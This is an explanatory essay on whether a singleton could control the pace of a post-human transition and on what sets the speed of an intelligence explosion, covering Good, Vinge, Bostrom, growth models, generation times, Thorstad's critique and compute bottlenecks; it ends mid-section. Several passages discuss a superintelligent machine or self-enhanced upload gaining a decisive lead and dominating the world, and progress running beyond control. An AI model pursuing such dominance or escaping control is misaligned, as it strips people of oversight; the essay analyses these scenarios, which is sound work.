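# Could a singleton control the pace of a post-human transition, and what sets the speed of an intelligence explosion?

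## What are a singleton, a post-human transition and an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that their capability grows faster and faster for a time. A post-human transition is the change from a world run by unaltered humans to one run by much more capable minds, whether machines, enhanced people or uploads (human minds transferred to a computer). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. These ideas come from different texts and decades, and none of them implies the other two. Together they raise the question of whether an agency with no rival could decide how quickly humanity passes through such a change, or whether the change would run at a speed that nobody chooses.

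### From the ultraintelligent machine to the post-human era

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, on one condition: it must be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* breaks off before the condition, which is a pity, since it is the only part of the passage about control.)

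In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the explosion. His remedy was to give them the aim of serving human beings, and he did not propose to slow anything down. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

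Good's premises imply that a machine could design a better machine, but not how quickly. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the loop could become very slow or stop. Whether it speeds up depends on how much research each further gain requires, which is a question for a growth model rather than a definition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He argued that once such minds drive progress, they will create even more intelligent minds in even less time, and the human era will end. He wrote that he would be surprised if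 this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argues by analogy that progress would be very fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran those simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap over humans. The analogy makes a jump in the speed of thought plausible, but it is much less useful for judging the extent to which thought, rather than experiments or factories, has limited progress.

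Vinge called what comes afterwards the "Post-Human era" and distinguished two kinds of mind that might exist in it. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality. He doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind might run for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts two parts of the post-human transition among the fundamental features of the human condition: whether some transformation of human biology will make people posthuman, and whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence. He sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. On this view, a post-human transition is one of several possible futures, and an intelligence explosion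 is only one way of getting there. Centuries of gradual genetic enhancement would also bring about the transition, while an intelligence explosion would not if it reached a limit early, with humans still in charge.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could reach it, while many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

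A singleton could take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) if nobody else had the power to threaten it or thwart its plans. It could also be an upload that enhanced itself to that level and came to dominate the world. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. All sufficiently advanced people or cultures might converge on the same values, and those values, together with everyone who holds them, would be an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code might also spread because it is self-enforcing. Its followers would be required to favour other followers, so once enough people followed it and could monitor one another well enough, holdouts would gain by joining. The code would create a singleton only if it prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

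Ordinary life could stay varied under any of these arrangements. A singleton could contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as the singleton might be almost undetectable from day to day, enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaving people alone.

Bostrom had made this point years earlier, when he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. In a mailing-list post of 22 November 1998, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind" (Bostrom, 1998). A singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones, including human minds. He said the concept had more to do with "global efficiency", and he left open what the efficiency was for. One possible goal was to let humans and posthumans pursue their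 own goals without coercion.

The later definition, from 2005, no longer requires efficiency, so a wasteful world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would qualify. Bostrom grants there that some singletons would be burdened by heavy bureaucracy. Pablo's entry on the term for the Effective Altruism Forum sets a different test, that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". A world with an unchallengeable ruler could fail this test.

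On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all held back but each party has reason not to. His examples are arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up its resources, extreme inequality after one state or group gains a decisive technological advantage, and evolutionary pathways that end in dystopia. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explores the evolutionary danger at length, through scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but the results are terrible.

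Two of the four examples are races, in which competitors may move at a speed that none of them wanted because each fears the others. An agency that could call off the race could, in principle, also set the speed. But Bostrom's definition does not mention the speed of research, and whether that speed is among the "major features" under a singleton's control probably varies across his examples of a singleton. A dictatorship could order laboratories to close, whereas a set of shared values has nobody to give the order and would hold research back only if the values already included restraint.

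### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. Part of his case is that humans have organised themselves at higher and higher levels over history, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to regional alliances and international bodies, and that extrapolating this trend leads to a single unit.

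He also expects technology to help. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI could make a singleton easier to form, and the security technologies could make it permanently stable. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with molecular precision) might give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to prevent others from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton as coordination problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both grew out of world wars.

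He also identifies two factors that work against a singleton. Cryptography makes strong central control harder, and people who judge that a singleton would do more harm than good may mount "enlightened resistance". Their judgement could be reasonable, because a singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation.

The historical argument looks the weakest. Bands, chiefdoms and states grew under pressure from rivals, but a final merger of everyone would have no outside rival to drive it, so the trend could level off at a handful of powers. The argument from a technological lead is more serious, and it is the one that connects the hypothesis to an intelligence explosion, since rapid growth can turn a short head start into a large gap in capability. But Bostrom predicts only that a singleton will form eventually, so one that formed a thousand years after the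 post-human transition would prove him right without having influenced the transition's speed.

### Speed of capability, speed of change and control

Discussions of whether anyone could control the transition often conflate how fast AI capability grows, how fast the world changes as a result, and whether anyone can alter either rate. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define "capabilities takeoff speed" as how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and "impact takeoff speed" as how quickly AI's effect on the world increases over the same period.

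*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures takeoff by the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This measures capability rather than adoption. If an AI system can do a company's accounts, the task counts towards the percentage even if the company keeps its accountants.

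Capability can change faster or more slowly than the world it affects. Slow adoption, licensing rules or a shortage of machinery would spread the effects of a sudden jump in capability over many years. Capability might also grow steadily while legal barriers limit its effects, then cause a great deal of change at once when the barriers fall or a system gets around them.

The speed of a transition does not determine whether anyone controls it. Industrialisation took generations, and no single authority set its rate. A much faster process might still be stoppable, for instance if one organisation owned all the computers it ran on. Speed does affect control, because a process that takes weeks leaves less time to notice, decide and act than one that takes decades. But the claim that a transition will be fast and the claim that nobody can control it need separate evidence. Vinge combined the two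 when he wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

Controlling the pace of the transition means being able to make it run slower, faster or in a different order than it otherwise would, and to sustain that change. For example, a government does not control the pace if it delays a research programme by six months but a rival's work then restores the old schedule.

It also matters whether the controller is trying to slow, stop, reorder or steer the transition. Slowing delays the transition without changing its outcome. Stopping prevents the transition for as long as the stop lasts. This requires much more control, since a slowdown can survive some cheating but a ban on a self-improving technology might not survive one successful cheat. Reordering changes which capabilities arrive first. Good's docility condition amounts to a requirement of this kind, that a way of keeping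 the machine under control should arrive no later than the machine. Steering changes what the post-human world is like, and could in principle be done without changing when the transition happens.

Vinge thought people could steer the singularity but not stop it. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But humans start the process and have some freedom to set its initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push might not be obvious. In the 1998 post, Bostrom similarly wrote that several paths beyond the singularity may be possible, and that human choices before it may decide which one happens.

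The argument against stopping assumes that someone else would continue. It is strong in a world of rival governments but much weaker against an established singleton, which by definition has no rival at its own level. It still has some force, because a company or faction beneath the singleton could gain by cheating, and a singleton able to defeat every challenger might still fail to find every hidden laboratory. Competition also makes the transition harder to steer than Vinge's avalanche metaphor suggests. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

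These arguments leave two positions. The first is that a singleton could slow, stop, reorder or steer the post-human transition because it would have no rivals to outrun, provided that it formed early enough and could enforce its decisions. The second is that competition, selection or the technology itself sets the pace, so any singleton would form too late, be unable to control those forces, or have gained its position only by moving as fast as it could.

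## What determines how fast an intelligence explosion runs?

### Bostrom's formula and two earlier objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reduced the speed of an intelligence explosion to a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so progress is fast when capable designers put in a lot of work and each further gain takes little effort. An explosion is possible because the system can become one of its own designers, so optimisation power rises as the system improves.

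Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow one unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines one of Bostrom's illustrations, which starts from a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months while the effort going into it stays constant. This implies that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence, halves each time the system's intelligence doubles. Bostrom then lets the system contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence. From the point when it contributes as much as everyone else combined, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This result depends heavily on falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant,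 the same feedback would produce only exponential growth, which could be quite slow.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson raised two objections to Vinge that apply equally to Bostrom's fraction. The first was that people use up the easy gains first, so further improvement gets harder. He was responding to a picture he thought some people had in mind, in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then does so again more quickly, and the task never gets harder. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually tails off. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), because the design work had become harder at the same time. Hanson's second objection was that a one-off rise in intelligence cuts the cost of some kinds of work only once, so output jumps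 once and growth afterwards need be no faster than before.

The philosopher Max More pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make anything smarter. He saw no reason why human-level machines would do better just by thinking faster, since they would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, and expected a surge rather than a singularity.

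Hanson's first point is right, and economists now build it into their models of the process. His second holds if intelligence rises once, from an outside cause. But if part of the extra output is AI research, the first jump helps cause another. More's comparison also leaves out an important difference between people and software. Halving the computing power an AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many of them, but a discovery in cognitive science does not create more cognitive scientists. Neither Hanson nor More settled whether the research force would grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

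It also matters whether speed or intelligence is exploding. The philosopher David Chalmers separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, much as Vinge separated faster minds from better ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a simple speed explosion that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In it, AIs do all the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. Each doubling makes the AIs twice as fast but no cleverer, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

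### A growth model with fixed chips

Recent work mostly models growth in the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He treats it as roughly a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Let L stand for research effort. Ord traces the usual equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

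growth rate of S = k × L^a × S^(−b)

Here k is a constant. The exponent a is the return to research effort. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate; if they duplicate one another's work, a is lower. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the growth rate from a given research team falls by a factor of 2^b, so growth keeps slowing if the number of human researchers is fixed.

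Once AI does all the research, L is no longer fixed. On a constant stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, so S can replace L in the equation:

growth rate of S = k × S^(a−b)

Growth speeds up if a is larger than b, stays exponential if they are equal and slows down if a is smaller. Researchers usually express this through the ratio r = a/b, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the quantity 1 + a − b, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

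Two examples show how much depends on this. Both start with S = 1 and a growth rate of 1 a year, which would double software every 0.69 years if it stayed constant.

Suppose first that a = 1 and b = 0.5, so r = 2. The solution is S = (1 − t/2)^(−2), with t in years. Software first doubles after 0.59 years, and each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to two years, so S goes to infinity at t = 2.

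With the values swapped, so that a = 0.5, b = 1 and r = 0.5, the solution becomes S = (1 + t/2)^2. The first doubling takes 0.83 years and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, even though AI still does all of the research and every improvement still adds to the research force. After ten years software is only 36 times as efficient as at the start.

| Time | S if r = 2 | S if r = 1 | S if r = 0.5 |
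|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 years | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 years | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 years | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

The values in the three columns are fairly close after a year, so an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one column for another, even though they later diverge widely.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed also depends on the gap between a and b, and just as much on the initial growth rate. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, r is again 2, but the model diverges after four years instead of two because the gap is half as large. If the initial growth rate were 5 a year instead of 1, the example that diverges in two years would diverge in under five months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect a large jump in the growth rate at the start.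 They argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research for long enough to measure r directly, so estimates come from research done by humans. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the model implies that software efficiency eventually grows a/b times as fast. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort therefore gives an estimate of r.

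Eth and Davidson estimate the rate of software improvement from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and use the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI research might create much more capable ones within months, without any more computing power.

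The value of r is highly uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates range from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies several estimation methods to different kinds of software, including chess programs, and notes that frequent measurements over time are rare. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI's work on training efficiency suggests an r of about 1.4, meaning that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

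Small errors in the inputs can move an estimate across the threshold. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. But researchers also have better tools and more computing power for experiments than they used to. If a fuller measure of research effort doubled every nine months, the same software progress would give an r of 0.75, which is too low for an explosion.

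Output is also hard to measure. The model requires an estimate of how many more AI researchers the same chips can run, but much of the data measures how efficiently developers can train a system to a given standard. Better software also makes systems more capable, and estimating how many extra copies of an ordinary researcher one better researcher is worth is partly guesswork. Counting these gains in quality could raise the estimate, while accounting for the omitted growth in computing power would lower it.

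I would not read much into the difference between an estimate of 0.8 and one of 1.4 on this evidence.

 Both are compatible with the data, and they imply opposite futures.

### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

With r = 2, the model predicts infinitely efficient software after two years. It stops making sense long before then, since the eleventh doubling would take less than a week, the twenty-first about five hours and the thirty-first about nine minutes. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. The usual claim is that the curve fits for a while, possibly across a very large range of capability, until progress runs into some limit.

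Ord adds a limit that the equations leave out. They treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose, in the example with r = 2, that gains feed back into research only every six months. After two years, software is then 8.8 times as efficient as at the start, instead of infinitely efficient. It is 72 times as efficient after three years and about 4,100 times after four. With the delay, efficiency no longer becomes infinite and the explosion comes later, but growth is still far faster than exponential.

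Ord proves that if the generation time has any minimum above zero, capability cannot become infinite in a finite period, however large the improvements are. Only finitely many improvements fit into the period, and each of them is finite. For capability to become infinite in a finite period, the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit.

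A true singularity therefore requires shorter cycles but not larger gains. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if each cycle multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. But if the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity, even if each cycle adds only 1/n to capability. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make cycles arbitrarily short. Redesigning the software tools around a model may take seconds, but designing better pretraining (the initial, most general stage of training) takes months.

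He considers the following sequence plausible. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, the cycles become shorter and growth accelerates. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it eventually levels off as the systems approach a ceiling. The acceleration would then be temporary, though it could still be an enormous change for anyone living through it.

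This makes acceleration a poor guide to what comes next. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would provide information that capability scores do not.

### Feedback between sectors and laboratories

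The model with fixed chips covers only software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

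Growth can therefore speed up even if r for software is below 1. In terms of the simpler model, if C is the stock of chips, the growth rate of software is proportional to C^a × S^(a−b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, growth slows down if C is fixed. But if better software leads to more chips, so that C rises in proportion to S^0.3, the exponent on S rises from −0.1 to +0.05 and growth speeds up.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as task automation advanced fast enough. They describe the simulation as simple, and Ord's argument applies to its singularity as much as to any other. The more useful finding is that modest automation in other sectors can help sustain acceleration.

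Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software by itself, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, and they cover whether progress would accelerate, not how fast. Chip production, the loop rated most likely to sustain acceleration, depends on factories, which take far longer to build than software takes to copy.

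Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the problem more like the spread of a disease. He defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI research as the extra research productivity an improvement creates, multiplied by the share that survives testing and other steps on the way into the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. The number equals r if every gain survives and capability is measured as the logarithm of S.

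Burtsev's version distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. A company that doubles its budget may advance much faster while its reproduction number stays below 1. The number may also rise above 1 without any visible acceleration, because the amplification is weak at first. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much research the company does in between. The number can fall below 1 again as good ideas run out.

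An industry can also cross the threshold when no single laboratory would cross it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain an explosion alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An authority that inspected each laboratory separately could find them all well below the threshold and miss that the industry had crossed it. Cutting budgets would slow progress, while restricting the flow of improvements between laboratories could bring the number back below 1. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and nobody has yet measured these quantities well enough to say which side of the threshold the industry is on.

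### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

Thorstad thinks supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have not justified the growth assumptions it depends on. He criticizes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which accelerating growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because many things grow quickly for a time and then level off. A 1960 model that closely fitted past world population growth projected an infinite population by 2026.

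Much of Thorstad's case rests on diminishing returns. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by enormously increasing its research effort. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem itself. Even small declines in productivity would add up to a very large one over many cycles.

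He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow the process, and that intelligence does not rise in proportion to computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

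Thorstad also responds to the positive arguments. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance assumes that the effort behind Moore's law was roughly constant, but it rose steeply. Bostrom also suggests that a human-level system could improve quickly by absorbing a large library. Thorstad grants that more data helps but sees no reason why it should produce superintelligence, and developers now train systems on vast collections of text long before they reach human level.

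These criticisms seriously weaken Bostrom's 18-month illustration and Chalmers's argument from Turing. They are less effective against the growth model, which already assumes that ideas get harder to find. In the example with r = 2, a given rate of growth requires 32 times as much research effort after ten doublings as it did at the start, which is the compounding that Thorstad describes. But the number of AI researchers has by then grown 1,024-fold, so growth is 32 times faster. Diminishing returns stop the acceleration only if they compound faster than the research force does.

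Evidence that research is getting harder is not enough to show that r is below 1. Thorstad presents Moore's law as a leading example of declining research productivity, but it implies an r of roughly 5 for chips. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. This does not show that AI software would explode, since software may have a lower r and faster chips require expensive new factories.

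Ord responds to the argument about chess by pointing out that Elo, the standard rating system, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds that one player beats another. A program whose Elo rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially on the underlying scale. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so a linear or exponential curve on one scale does not show whether progress is slow or fast.

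Ord's paper also supports Thorstad in two ways. A system with unlimited computing efficiency might still do badly at work whose quality is hard to check automatically, so an explosion in efficiency need not produce a mind that surpasses humans at everything. Returns over any finite period also cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating, which is close to Thorstad's complaint that supporters extrapolate from a single point on the curve. Even if r was 1.4 in the past, it could fall below 1 after a few more doublings.

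The best reply to Thorstad is therefore to defend a weaker claim than the hypothesis he attacks. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how much progress would fit into a short period before the explosion ran out. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. They call their model "extremely basic" and do not put much faith in the specific numbers. But a burst of that size would not require growth to continue until machines were as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice, and Thorstad's arguments give much less reason to rule it out.

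## What could hold the speed down?

The growth model in the previous section has a single input, research effort. Real AI research also needs chips, time and some human work, and a longer boom would need factories and power stations. These other inputs matter less if extra AI labour can replace them. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it does not.

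### How a scarce input limits the rest

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up all but ten of them. If AI does its share of the work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is about five times as fast. If AI works a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 11 days. The project can never take less than ten days, so it speeds up at most tenfold, however fast the AI works.

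This example allows no substitution. In practice, a company short of chips can put more work into using them well, so economists use a formula in which the degree of substitution can be adjusted. The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative prices change. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of chips leads firms to use 2% more chips per worker. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

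With equal weights on labour and chips and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is

output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/chips)

At an elasticity of 0.5, one unit each of labour and chips gives an output of 1. Ten units of labour with the same chips give 1.8, and unlimited labour gives only 2, because the fixed supply of chips still limits output. For other elasticities below 1, the ceiling is 2^(e/(1−e)), where e is the elasticity. The ceiling rises steeply as e approaches 1, and at 1 there is no ceiling.

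| AI labour, with chips fixed | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at 0.83 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

Even without a ceiling, progress may not accelerate. At an elasticity of 1, with chips given a weight of a half, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 41%, or half a doubling. Better software then adds half as much to research as the simple growth model assumes, so r, the return to research, has to be above 2 rather than above 1 for progress to accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives chips a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective return to about a third of its value and puts it below 1.

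### Chips for experiments

AI researchers find out what works mostly by running experiments, which use chips. A company with a million automated researchers and no new chips could choose and design its experiments much better, but eventually there would be little room to improve them further. Since ideas get harder to find, it would also need more experiments for each new idea.

Epoch AI has supported this objection with an estimate from American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That value would cap the speed-up in research at five or six times. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014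 and 2024, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

The first version of the model treats raw computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means chips and researchers can easily replace each other. The second version instead counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, on the theory that small experiments teach little about large models, and gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

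The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. The first version uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the companies were shifting their spending towards the cheaper input, as they would if computing could substitute for researchers. The second version uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the largest training runs, which rose relative to wages because those runs grew so quickly. In this version, the companies spent a growing share on computing even as its price rose, which suggests that they could not do without it.

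The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input whose effect the second version is meant to estimate. The first version's elasticity of 2.58 also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but with an elasticity below 1 the inputs would be complements, and their model would rule out a software explosion unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it does not establish that the inputs are complements.

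The elasticity may also change during an explosion. Whitfill has pointed out that if it fell below 1 partway through, progress might accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is the fullest reply to the objection. He reports that economy-wide estimates of the elasticity imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current pace. He gives these estimates little weight because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as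 its best one rather than its median one.

Davidson also finds the lower ceilings implausible in themselves. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of the process, so he thinks they would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case a limited supply of chips would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but might slow the later stages greatly. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

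The table only partly supports the claim that the bottleneck binds late. At an elasticity of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in AI labour makes research ten times as fast, compared with 32 times at an elasticity of 1. Acceleration also stops well before output nears the ceiling. After the thousandfold increase, another 1% of labour adds only 0.2% to research effort, so r would have to be above 5 for growth to keep speeding up, far above the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision.

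Davidson's case therefore depends heavily on his argument that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so both inputs grow together and the ceiling disappears. This fails if only near-frontier experiments are informative, since those get larger as the models do. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second version, but weaker evidence that a fixed stock of chips would be enough, because the supply of chips for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period.

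### The time a training run takes

Training accounts for part of the delay that Ord calls the generation time. In early 2025, training a leading model from scratch took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two quite different estimates of how much this would delay an explosion.

The first comes from a simple calculation. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which is the note's rough central estimate. For training runs to keep up, they must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one extra doubling of efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios where one doubling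 would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the requirement to two.

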